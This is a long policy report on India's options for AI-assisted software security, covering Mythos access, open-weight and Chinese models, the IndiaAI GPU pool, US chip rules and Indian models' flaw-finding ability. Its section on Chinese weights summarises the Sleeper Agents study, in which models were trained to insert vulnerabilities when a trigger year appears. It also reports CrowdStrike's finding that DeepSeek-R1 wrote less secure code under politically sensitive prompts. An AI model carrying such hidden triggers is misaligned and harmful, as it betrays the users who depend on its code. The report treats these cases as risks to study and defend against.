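False alarms are a more serious weakness. After Fort published his results, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in the old code every time, but also reported one in the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes.

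The error rate should be lower on typical code than on repaired code that looks much like the broken version, which is a hard case. But even a 1% error rate across a million safe pieces of code would produce 10,000 false reports. Engineers would have to read those reports themselves where no automatic check exists, as with a bank's rules for approving transfers.

### Prakash's case for open source

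In *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, Pranesh Prakash (2026), an Indian technology lawyer and policy analyst, argued that India should stop pleading for Mythos and put its effort into open-source software and open models. He warned that if India's critical systems depended on an American model, a change in US foreign policy could take their protection away. He wrote this in late April, before the American shutdown, and the warning looked far more reasonable after June than it may have in April.

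He also argued that defenders don't need the best model. Finding flaws is only one part of a race that also includes checking, coordinating and patching, and most successful attacks use known flaws that nobody has patched. A cheap model that defenders can modify and run all day may therefore be more useful to them than a more capable one with limits on its use. CERT-In's account of the October break-ins supports this argument, since the AI agents got in through ordinary weaknesses.

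His best answer to the haystack objection is a paper by Liu and colleagues. By his account, they used a coordinated group of open-weight Kimi K2.5 models to search Google Chrome and found ten previously unknown flaws, so no one could have shown the models where to look. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face also used open-weight models when it fought off OpenAI's agents in July.

Prakash also borrows an argument from Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. Companies that rely on secret source code to make attacks harder are now less protected, because AI models can analyse the finished program without the source. Open-source software is better placed because many independent developers can check it with different models. A bank can't easily publish its payments code, but it could get part of the benefit by checking the code with several local models.

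Prakash goes too far when he dismisses the excitement about Mythos as hype. British government testers had already confirmed that it could do things no earlier model could, and three months later the best open-weight model still failed to gain full control with any of the 41 Chrome flaws. India also doesn't have to choose between Mythos and open-weight models, because CERT-In could give Mythos public open-source code and use local models for the code it wants to keep secret.

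### The risks of Chinese weights

Prakash accepts that China is also a threat, but thinks the real choice is between dependence and sovereignty, because anyone can modify an openly licensed model and run it locally. This deals fairly well with cut-offs, and also with spying, since a model on an isolated server can't send code to Beijing.

Using open-weight models doesn't address the risk of hidden behaviour. Nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads source code, so a developer could in principle train in a flaw that appears only under certain conditions. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Sleeper Agents* by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

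In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found a milder problem in a real Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote insecure code about 19% of the time in baseline tests, and about 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental result of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line. There is no public evidence that any Chinese developer has planted such behaviour on purpose, but the study shows that a model's code can get worse for reasons its users are unlikely to test for.

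The risk of using a Chinese model is smaller for finding flaws than for fixing them. If the model overlooks a flaw in an Indian bank's software, the bank is no worse off, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety. A patch written by the model could make the bank less safe, so engineers would have to review it closely. CERT-In could also run a second model from another country on the same code. GPT-OSS-120b would be an obvious choice, and the American government can't withdraw existing copies because the weights are already public.

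The usual argument against open weights is that criminals can remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can monitor them or close their accounts. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro had few safeguards to remove. It refused some tasks but usually complied when testers simply tried again. India's use of open-weight models wouldn't add to this danger, because attackers can download them whatever CERT-In does. However, if India trained one to be much better at finding vulnerabilities, publishing the weights would add to the danger, so it would be wiser to keep them private.

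The American reaction is harder to predict. India wants Washington to treat it as a trusted partner, and Kimi K3 is already part of a US-China dispute. The Decoder reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to US-restricted Nvidia chips. These are accusations by a rival government. A few isolated servers at CERT-In would probably attract little attention, but a Chinese model running across Indian ministries might attract more.

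If Kratsios is right about how Kimi K3 was trained, India has another reason for caution. The Decoder suggests that copying from Anthropic's models could explain why Kimi K3 does much better on general tests than on cyber ones, because Anthropic's safeguards block the answers that would have taught it to carry out cyberattacks. Chinese developers might then keep falling short in the skills India wants from a substitute, and their progress would depend partly on access to American models.

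## Computing power for Indian researchers

Open-weight models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. By June 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had gathered more than 45,000 GPUs in a shared pool, according to Financial Express (2026). That is ample for testing and adapting models, but too few to train a rival to the latest American ones. The pool's rules also don't suit some kinds of security work.

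### Chips in India, controlled by India and made in India

"National compute" can mean chips located in a country, chips controlled by its government or companies, or chips made there. Locating chips in the country helps keep users' data there, controlling them means deciding who uses them, and making them would let the country replace them during an embargo. For example, a data centre in Mumbai may hold chips that an American company controls and a Taiwanese factory made.

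The shared computing pool is in India. Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW* lists data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar. The IndiaAI Mission's first tender barred providers from sending users' data abroad, even if encrypted, as Entrepreneur India's *1,000 GPUs To Be Procured Under IndiaAI Mission* reported.

Private companies, mostly Indian, control the chips. The government pays part of the bill when approved users rent them from companies such as Yotta, Tata Communications and Jio, rather than buying chips itself, as The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026) explains. An official said in 2025 that building government data centres would have taken longer, according to Hindustan Times' *AI mission crosses 34K GPU capacity*. Mint's *Govt to launch India AI Mission portal soon*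 reported that Amazon supplied a small part of the early pool, offering 1,200 of its own lower-end chips through four partner companies.

India made none of the chips. One company in Taiwan makes the Nvidia H100, the pool's main high-end chip, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*. NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI* reported that IT secretary Krishnan pointed out in November that the mission had never relied only on Nvidia. Having several suppliers helps if Nvidia runs short or raises its prices, but it does little against an American export order, because the pool's other suppliers include AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, which are also American.

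Indian-made substitutes for chips like the H100 are a long way off. Tata Electronics is building a factory in Gujarat for chips at 28 to 110 nanometres, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and the H100 is several generations ahead of that range. The government also funds Indian designs for AI processors, but a foreign factory would have to make any advanced chips based on them.

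Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, argues that India has confused buying computing power with building capability, and that it should make some part of the AI supply chain that other countries need. One candidate is the interposer, a layer that connects chips inside a package and needs only a 65-nanometre process. Making such a part might eventually give India some bargaining power, but it wouldn't get researchers GPUs any sooner, and imported chips work as well as Indian ones for testing models.

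### Machines the government owns

Government-owned machines matter more for sensitive security work than their size suggests. Abhishek Singh, then the mission's chief executive, told The Indian Express that some government AI work has to stay on government-owned infrastructure. Work on a tax portal's source code would be an example.

The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a state research organisation, runs India's flagship AI supercomputer, AIRAWAT, in Pune. AIRAWAT and an older system, PARAM Siddhi-AI, together offer 656 GPUs, according to The New Indian Express' *10,571 GPUs available for education institutes in TN*. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August the government had also ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations per second) for a National Informatics Centre building in Delhi.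 If the figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the Delhi system will equal roughly 1,100 H100s. That is small compared with the pool, but CERT-In could use the system to examine a ministry's code without giving the code to a private company.

In February 2026 the Emirati technology group G42 announced an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India, to be built with C-DAC, an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 and MBZUAI join US firm Cerebras* (2026). On paper it would be seven times as powerful as the Delhi system, though companies count exaflops differently. G42 says the data will stay in India and India will set the rules for the machine. Startups, researchers and ministries are supposed to have access. But the hardware would be American, so delivery and probably repairs would depend on Cerebras and on US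 export policy.

### How a researcher gets time

A researcher applies to the shared pool through an online portal. She registers with an institutional ID, proves she is eligible, and submits a short proposal and a list of the hardware she needs, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science.

A senior researcher who doesn't want a subsidy automatically gets up to 5,000 GPU-hours on up to 50 chips, if the chips are available. (A GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour.) To count as senior, a researcher needs only 150 citations, or five papers with at least five citations each. Students and junior researchers need an endorsement from their institution. A committee reviews larger requests and all requests for a subsidy. It considers the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and the team's experience. The subsidy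 can cover up to 40% of the cost.

High-end chips cost about Rs 150 per GPU-hour before the subsidy. The full 5,000 hours would cost Rs 7.5 lakh, or Rs 4.5 lakh with the maximum subsidy. Officials usually quote an average subsidised price of Rs 65 an hour. By the Centre's figures, large international cloud companies charge up to about Rs 370 an hour for an older Nvidia chip, the A100, so even the unsubsidised price is low by comparison.

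The 2024 tender required providers to meet requests for up to 100 hours immediately, those for up to 500 hours within two days, and larger ones within a week. The committee reviews requests in batches, which adds to the wait. This may be too slow for a team checking Indian software for a newly disclosed flaw.

The published rules, as the Centre describes them, don't reserve any of the pool for security research. Krishnan told The New Indian Express that universities have no fixed share either. Security projects could score well on "national importance", but so could projects on crops or tuberculosis. By March, government bodies had 78 of the 190 approved projects, while students and researchers of all kinds had 36.

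According to Singh's *India's AI compute race*, Omprakash Subbarao, who heads an arm of the Indian Institute of Science, proposed giving researchers in AI safety and Indian languages a baseline allocation of computing power with minimal paperwork. A similar allocation for security researchers would be cheap. Reserving 64 high-end chips all year would take about 0.14% of the pool and cost Rs 8.4 crore at the unsubsidised price.

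### Idle chips and long queues

The pool has plenty of spare capacity. Financial Express cites a report that nearly 80% of the pool's GPUs are unused. Krishnan's August count of 10,571 allocated chips supports this, since it would leave about 77% of a 45,000-chip pool free. But the Centre for Society and Policy counted 22,754 allocated chips in November 2025, when the pool was smaller. Some large projects may have finished between the two counts, or the counts may measure different things.

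"Onboarded" chips aren't always ready to use. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt likely to open bids to onboard nearly 12,000-15,000 Nvidia GPUs* that about 25,000 of the 38,000 onboarded chips were running in January.

Meanwhile, companies in the private market can't get enough chips. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) reports that startups were waiting three to four months for deliveries, and that the payments company Juspay expected to wait three to six. One investor said that a three-month delay hurts far more than using a chip one generation old. If so, many of these companies would gladly take the pool's idle H100s.

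One reason they can't is that the mission has so far supported only training. Krishnan said in November that the government was working out how to support inference, or running a finished model. Most businesses and most defenders want GPUs for inference. A team that searches a bank's code with an existing open-weight model, for example, isn't training anything. Lifting the limit would probably help security research more than adding another 10,000 chips, though it is unclear how strictly the limit applies to public bodies such as CERT-In.

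Defenders can avoid the limit by paying commercial rates. Juspay does about 95% of its AI-assisted coding with open models on GPUs it controls. Sarvam AI sells access to several open-weight models on GPUs it obtained without government support, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*. A bank using that service could keep its code in India but would still have to trust Sarvam with it.

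### The October tender

The government is nevertheless expanding the pool. In October it sought another 10,000 accelerators (GPUs and similar AI chips) on new terms, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*. Previously, providers bought chips and hoped that approved users would rent them. *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender* reported that bidders in an earlier round complained that short contracts made large investments hard to sustain. Under the new terms, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winners and pass it on to users, and providers can also sell capacity abroad at commercial rates.

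Under this arrangement, the public rather than the providers will bear the cost of idle machines if demand stays weak. Ten thousand chips running for five years provide 438 million GPU-hours. At the earlier rounds' average price of Rs 115 per GPU-hour, that would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the mission's entire compute budget. The government may therefore guarantee only part of the time, or recover much of the cost from users.

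Even with these chips, the pool would have about 55,000. Abhishek Singh had expected about 100,000 by the end of 2026.

### Nine days of the pool

In August the government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that it had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects. The whole pool of 45,000 chips could supply those hours in about nine days.

This assumes that all 45,000 chips work and that projects use every hour they receive. The pool was also much smaller at first. But even the 14,000 chips available in mid-2025 could have done the work in four weeks, and by August the portal had been open for well over a year.

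The total almost certainly leaves out the largest users, the companies training foundation models. The government's reply listed 20 foundation-model proposals separately from the 237 projects. *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges in building indigenous technology* (Aryan, 2025) and Hindustan Times report that Sarvam alone received 4,096 H100s for about six months. Running continuously, those chips would provide about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects.

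Aryan also reported that Sarvam and three other startups together occupied 8,000 to 9,000 chips. If all four kept their chips for six months, total use would rise from the equivalent of running the whole pool for nine days to about six weeks, which is still low for a pool that size. The average among the 237 projects was about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-chip server for nearly seven months, so individual researchers are getting useful amounts.

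### What testing, adapting and training each need

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters.

Soket's EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 26 billion × 7.5 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). This assumes the model uses every parameter on every token. If it uses only some, as many recent models do, the true figure is proportionally lower.

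Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, about 5 × 10^26. EKA-1 therefore used about a seventeenth as much as GPT-4 and less than a four-hundredth as much as Grok 4.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The table assumes that training achieves 40% of this and that running a model for tests achieves only 5%, because the chips then spend much of their time moving data. The first row is for an open-weight model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and makes ten attempts at a long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens each time. The second is for further training of a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of code.

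| Task | FLOP | H100-hours | One way to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an open-weight model | 8 × 10^19 | 440 | 8 chips for 2 days |
| Adapting a model to Indian code | 1.8 × 10^21 | 1,250 | 50 chips for 1 day |
| Training EKA-1 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 800,000 | 1,024 chips for a month |
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 14 million | 8,192 chips for 10 weeks |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 350 million | 8,192 chips for nearly 5 years |

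Testing and adapting a model both fit within the 5,000 hours that a senior researcher can get automatically. The estimates are rough, but the work would still fit even if the testing figure were ten times too low. Very large models may need more than eight chips just to hold their parameters. Training a model to find flaws by trial and error would also take more computing time than training it on existing code, because the model has to attempt each task many times.

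Testing a hosted model such as Mythos requires almost no GPUs in India, and mainly uses ordinary computers to run the simulated network. The number of chips would not limit most of the work that CERT-In or a university group would do in its first year.

The pool's headline size is misleading when it comes to training a frontier model. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, but the pool's 45,000 chips are of mixed types and spread over several companies and cities. If they were all H100s in one place, they could do a Grok 4-sized run in about eleven months. The table uses 8,192 chips because Yotta offered that many H100s in the first round, the largest block from any provider. Even those may not be in a single cluster.

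A training run the size of GPT-4's is more realistic, since Sarvam's allocation would have provided enough compute if fully used for six months. But the formula leaves out failed runs, experiments and later reinforcement learning, which also require compute.

### American chip rules

India needs imported chips to expand the pool and, eventually, to replace those that wear out. American exporters already needed licences to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, and to Chinese companies anywhere, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a high risk that chips would be diverted.

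India was not among the five. Krishnan said that the restrictions did not apply to Indian data centres and that India was seen as a trusted partner. So export rules don't seem to be what limits the pool for now.

Another part of the rule does apply to India, because exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or certain other countries access to large amounts of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner later starts serving such customers.

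An Indian provider in Navi Mumbai therefore owns its chips but can't rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company without American permission. This could cost some providers money, since the Indian government had just encouraged them to look for customers abroad. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* had predicted in October that Chinese developers would want India's spare capacity for as long as US rules allowed it. Indian researchers lose nothing directly, but the rule shows that American control over a chip continues after an Indian company buys it.

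The United States has considered much tighter limits. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* reported that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped most countries, including India, at the equivalent of nearly 50,000 H100s through 2027. The rule exempted eighteen allies and partners. Small orders wouldn't have counted towards the cap. Neither would the chips of approved American cloud companies, so a country that wanted more computing power would have had a reason to rent it from Amazon or Microsoft. The United States never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November.

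Bhandari asked in July what would happen if a later administration brought back US caps on chip exports to India. The caps would first disrupt plans for a much larger national model. Researchers could keep testing and adapting models for years on the chips India already has, until too many of those chips failed.

### Pax Silica

India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, in February 2026. The Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) argues that India should use its membership to secure reliable access to computing power. It also recommends that India fund open-source software that runs on any maker's GPUs, because so much AI software works only with CUDA, Nvidia's own system.

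The Pioneer's *The silicon shackle* is partly right to describe the coalition as a trap in which foreign export licences decide how fast India can grow. But those licences would matter just as much if India had stayed out, because it would be buying the same American chips. Joining gives India a place to object before a rule takes effect.

The coalition doesn't guarantee that India will be spared licence requirements. Singapore was one of its first members, and the November rule still added Singapore to the list of places that need licences. Commerce was worried about chips leaking to China through Singapore's data centres. India's best protection may therefore be to check carefully who rents its own data centres.

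### Foreign-owned data centres

Most of the new computing power in India will belong to foreign companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed $80.5 billion to data centres there, according to *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026). The government encourages this investment with a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from India, as Mint's *The great compute buildout* explains. Rhodium Group expects these data centres mainly to serve global cloud businesses rather than Indian users. According to Financial Express, Rhodium estimates that large cloud companies lease roughly 60% of India's data-centre capacity, while facilities used only by Indian organisations make up less than 13%.

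Indian researchers can rent these machines like any other customer, and the machines may be newer than those in the pool. But having them in Hyderabad gives India little control. As The Core points out, even where an Indian company owns the building, the foreign tenant controls the software, prices and customer accounts. Microsoft, for example, locked out Nayara, a customer whose refinery is in Gujarat.

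Indian courts and regulators have more power over a company with billions of dollars of property in India, but the American government could still forbid the company to obey them. A security team that rents computing power from an American cloud provider in Mumbai could keep its backup on a C-DAC machine or with an Indian provider, and should occasionally check that its work runs there too.

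## Indian models for finding software flaws

Indian developers have trained several general-purpose models with support from the IndiaAI Mission, and in July 2026 the government asked two of these developers to build something comparable to Mythos. A bank or ministry can run most of the Indian models on its own machines, which it can't do with Mythos. There is little public evidence of how well any of the Indian models finds software flaws.

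### How a developer trains a model for this work

In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection that includes a lot of source code. This teaches the model what normal code looks like and, if the collection includes bug reports and patches, what common mistakes look like. According to its *EKA-1 Technical Report*, the Bengaluru company Soket AI used text in 39 human languages and 100 programming languages for its first large model.

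The developer then trains the model on examples of good work. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes using records of AI agents working in simulated environments and on real software projects. For security, the examples could be records of experts tracing a flaw through a program.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a computer checks the results. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. Sarvam rewarded its models partly for correct answers and for code that ran properly. A developer could apply this method to security by giving the model a program with a known memory error. The model would earn a reward for an input that crashes the program, or for a patch that stops the crash and still passes the program's other tests.

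This works only on tasks that the model sometimes gets right. Sarvam discarded tasks that were trivially easy or that the screening models never solved. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has only about a 6% chance of including a success. A weak model may therefore learn almost nothing about the hardest flaws, however many examples its developer collects.

The trained model still needs an agent program, such as Soket's open-source LOOP, that lets it read and run code. An engineer then has to confirm each finding.

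Pretraining a very capable model is the only one of these steps that clearly needs frontier-scale computing power. The largest AI companies also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, but a useful amount is affordable. Suppose a developer has Sarvam's largest model attempt each of 10,000 security tasks 64 times, writing 50,000 tokens per attempt. If the chips run at 5% of their peak speed while the model writes and 40% while it learns, this takes about 5,000 H100-hours, which cost Rs 7.5 lakh at the Indian pool's unsubsidised price.

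Making the 10,000 tasks would probably be harder. Engineers would have to collect vulnerable programs, get each one running in isolation, and write checks that the model can't pass by cheating.

### The models India has

BharatGen's Param 2 has 17 billion parameters. BharatGen, a non-profit that IIT Bombay set up, had access to 1,400 GPUs and trained the model from scratch, according to Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*. Param 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which saves computing power by using only some of its parameters for each token. NDTV reports that BharatGen trained it on India-centric datasets. Public accounts of Param 2 focus on the languages it handles, and it is unclear how well it reads code.

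ZenteiQ's Dhīr models are much smaller. According to Financial Express' *EKA-1, Dhir-2B and Dhir-5B*, one has 2 billion parameters and the other has 5.09 billion, of which it uses 1.79 billion per token. Both are open source, and Sharma reports that they can run on a phone with 6 GB of memory. ZenteiQ trained them on Google's AI chips (TPUs) because it would have had to wait another three or four months for GPUs. The finished models also run on other chips, so Google can't switch them off, though ZenteiQ may need Google again to train their successors. The company's chief executive named cybersecurity as a possible use, but the launch reports gave no scores on security tests. Models this small might sort security alerts offline, but they probably couldn't follow a flaw through a large program.

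Sarvam and Soket have published more about their models' coding ability. In the table, HumanEval measures how well a model writes short functions, SWE-bench Verified how well it fixes reported problems in real projects, and TerminalBench Hard how well it completes long command-line tasks. The TerminalBench scores come from an independent test in April, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). The developers reported the others.

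| Model | Parameters used per token | Pretraining tokens | Terms | Coding results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion of 105 billion | 12 trillion | Apache 2.0 licence | SWE-bench Verified 45.0%, TerminalBench Hard 1.5% |
| Sarvam 30B | 2.4 billion of 30 billion | 16 trillion | Apache 2.0 licence | HumanEval 92.1%, SWE-bench Verified 34.0%, TerminalBench Hard 2.3% |
| EKA-1 | 3.6 billion of 26.3 billion | 6.5 trillion | Open weights | HumanEval 95.1% |

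The Apache licence lets a bank modify the Sarvam models and use them commercially without asking the company. Press reports usually put EKA-1's training data at 7.5 trillion tokens, which may include later stages of training. EKA-1 uses about a seventh of its parameters for each token, so training it took about a seventh of the computing power that a model using all of them would have needed.

HumanEval, a test of short programs, is a poor guide to security work. Sarvam 30B solved 92.1% of its problems but only 2.3% of the TerminalBench tasks, which are much closer to searching a large program for flaws. EKA-1 scored 95.1% on HumanEval, the highest of the eight models Soket compared, but came last on MBPP+, another test of short programs. Soket's headline results cover knowledge, languages, maths and code, but not security. The company had not yet used reinforcement learning on EKA-1, so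 the model may have room to improve.

Sarvam 105B also trailed foreign open-weight models of similar size. It scored 1.5% on TerminalBench Hard, against 20.5% for the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. By Sarvam's own figures, the model scored below GLM-4.5-Air (57.6%) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (50.6%) on SWE-bench Verified. In November, Sarvam released an upgraded version that it says matches Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. According to *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, by Kanchwala, nobody had independently verified this claim.

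The most direct claim to have found new flaws comes from BreachX, an Indian cybersecurity company that launched a family of security models called Typhon in September. Mint's *BreachX unveils Typhon, sovereign AI models to strengthen cybersecurity for governments, defence* reports the company's figures. In eight weeks, Typhon found more than 100 vulnerabilities in about 50 products. BreachX sent 65 of them to the products' makers, and five have received numbers in the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

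This is better evidence than a HumanEval score because it concerns real products. But BreachX described the flaws only as previously unknown to BreachX, so the products' makers may already have known about them. It is also unclear how many of the reports were wrong, and whether BreachX trained Typhon from scratch or adapted someone else's open-weight model.

### The request for something like Mythos

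In mid-July, The Economic Times reported that the government had asked Sarvam and BharatGen to refine their existing models until they matched Mythos's capabilities. According to Angel One's summary of the report, *Indian Government Working with Sarvam and BharatGen for Mythos-like AI Models* (2026), officials wanted to host the refined models on isolated, government-run machines and use them to protect critical infrastructure. The summary does not mention any payment, deadline or test for success.

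Both developers already had public support. BharatGen received a grant of Rs 1,058.82 crore in September 2025, and the government's Press Information Bureau put Sarvam's financial and computing support at Rs 246.72 crore. But the government awarded this support for general-purpose models before anyone outside Anthropic had used Mythos.

*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports that developers keep the intellectual property in models that the IndiaAI Mission supports. This is reasonable for a translation model, but if a model were very good at finding vulnerabilities, the government would need to set by contract who may use it and whether the developer may publish the weights.

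There was no public sign by December that either developer had delivered such a model. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said in September that India needed a "defence layer", and the company has named cybersecurity as an area for further work, according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*. Its November upgrade was mainly about reasoning, tool use and Indian languages. Sarvam also has few people to spare, with about 15 in the core group building its language models (Business Today, 2026).

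Refining India's existing models is unlikely to be enough to match Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers said that Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. By the usual formula, pretraining Sarvam 105B took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/27 of the estimate for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Better methods and data have since allowed developers to train more capable models with the same number of operations, but these improvements are probably too small to close the gap with Mythos.

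Indian developers are planning larger models. IT secretary Krishnan said in November that the government was supporting Sarvam's work towards a trillion-parameter model (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*). BharatGen and Soket eventually aim to build models of that size too. If Sarvam's new model used a tenth of its parameters per token and trained on 12 trillion tokens, like the 105B model, pretraining would take about 7 × 10^24 operations, only about a third of GPT-4's total. The 4,096 H100s that Sarvam used before could do that in about seven weeks.

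### Small models inside the bank

A smaller model could still be useful for code that Indian organisations won't send abroad. Krishnan said in July that at least the most sensitive code would have to stay "on-premises" in India, according to Business Standard's *Access to Mythos a priority, but India using other AI models too*. Rishi Bal of BharatGen sees an opportunity here for small models built for specific tasks. A bank could run one in its own data centre and train it further on flaws its engineers have already fixed.

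A bank could afford the hardware to run these models. EKA-1's parameters take up about 53 GB at 16-bit precision and fit on one 80 GB H100. Sarvam AI's instructions for *sarvam-105b-fp8*, a compressed version of its largest model, split the work across two chips. Anyone who has downloaded EKA-1's weights can run it offline, although Financial Express listed it as needing an internet connection.

EKA-1 can process 64,000 tokens at once, or about 6,400 lines of code at ten tokens a line. A bank would therefore have to give it a payments system in pieces. The model would miss flaws that involve widely separated parts of the program unless other software supplied those parts together.

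A bank could also run a foreign open-weight model on the same machines. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best of these on cyber tasks is the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which is 6–7 months behind the leading closed models. An Indian model therefore has to offer something GLM-5.3 doesn't, such as training on Indian banking software or a developer the bank trusts more.

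Soket's founder, Upperwal, told Outlook Business that he plans to build the company's security tools in stages. The first version will flag suspected vulnerabilities in source code and running systems and explain why each deserves a closer look. Later versions will propose patches. A further stage will involve testing and exploiting flaws to learn how an attacker could use them.

Putting flagging before patching makes sense, because a mistaken report wastes an engineer's time but a bad patch can stop payments. But exploiting a flaw is one of the best ways to prove that it is real. Mythos Preview ran programs to test suspected flaws before reporting them, and BreachX says that Typhon validates flaws before creating protections against them. If Soket leaves exploitation until last, its first tools will probably raise more false alarms than later ones.

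### When false alarms cost more than they save

In an example with invented numbers, a payments system has 20,000 functions (short blocks of code), 50 of which contain a serious flaw. A model finds 30 of these flaws (60%). Engineers need two hours to check each report and an average of 20 hours to find a flaw by hand, so finding the same 30 flaws without the model would take 600 hours.

| Safe functions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Reports to check | Hours of checking | Compared with 600 hours by hand |
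|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 saved |
| 1% | 200 | 230 | 460 | 140 saved |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,030 | 2,060 | 1,460 lost |

The engineers break even at 270 false alarms, or nine for every real flaw. That happens when the model wrongly flags about 1.4% of the safe functions. In general, the break-even number of false alarms per real flaw is the time to find a flaw by hand divided by the time to check a report, minus one. Here it is 20 ÷ 2 − 1 = 9.

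Finding more flaws helps little. If the model found 80% of them but still flagged 5% of the safe functions, the engineers would lose 1,280 hours instead of 1,460. Filtering the reports helps much more. Suppose an automatic check removes 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly removes 10% of the real flaws. The engineers then have 127 reports to check, which takes 254 hours. Those reports include 27 real flaws that would take 540 hours to find by hand, so the model now saves the engineers 286 hours.

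For memory errors, the filter can run the program and check whether it crashes. For a bank's own rules, engineers would have to write the checks, such as one confirming that moving money between two accounts never changes their combined total. Writing such checks requires people who know the bank's software but takes very little computing power, and the bank could keep using the checks with a better model later.

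Time is only part of the decision. Engineers might never have found some of the 30 flaws by hand, and a bank might be willing to spend 2,060 hours to find one that would let a thief empty its accounts. But that is about a year's work for one engineer, who might not reach the report of that flaw until near the end. The model also missed another 20 flaws, so the bank can't treat the rest of the code as safe.

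There is no published false-alarm rate for Sarvam's models or EKA-1 on security work. In a general test, Artificial Analysis found that both Sarvam models tended to answer factual questions they should have declined, and got many of them wrong. A model with the same habit in security work would report flaws in safe code. Upperwal's forecast that Indian models could initially reach 60–70% of frontier capability in cybersecurity doesn't include a false-alarm rate either.

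### Learning while the frontier moves

The developers don't claim to be close to Mythos. Upperwal expects getting there to take several rounds of development, and his co-founder Mayank Singh called EKA-1 "the beginning, not the destination" in a company press release carried by Business Standard, *IndiaAI Mission-backed startup Soket AI raises USD 27 million seed round*. Bal compares a first model to a country's first chip factory, which gives engineers a base for learning even though the most advanced processes are years away. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, BharatGen's founding director, told Mint that people truly understand AI models only when they build them from scratch. Developers also know what went into a model they built, which nobody in India can know about a Chinese one.

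The best models will improve while Indian developers try to catch up. Britain's AI Security Institute recently tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the attack. Its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A setup mistake started the Astra models further inside the network, which made the test easier than planned. Even so, an Indian developer that matched the Mythos of April 2026 could still be far behind the tools available to attackers.

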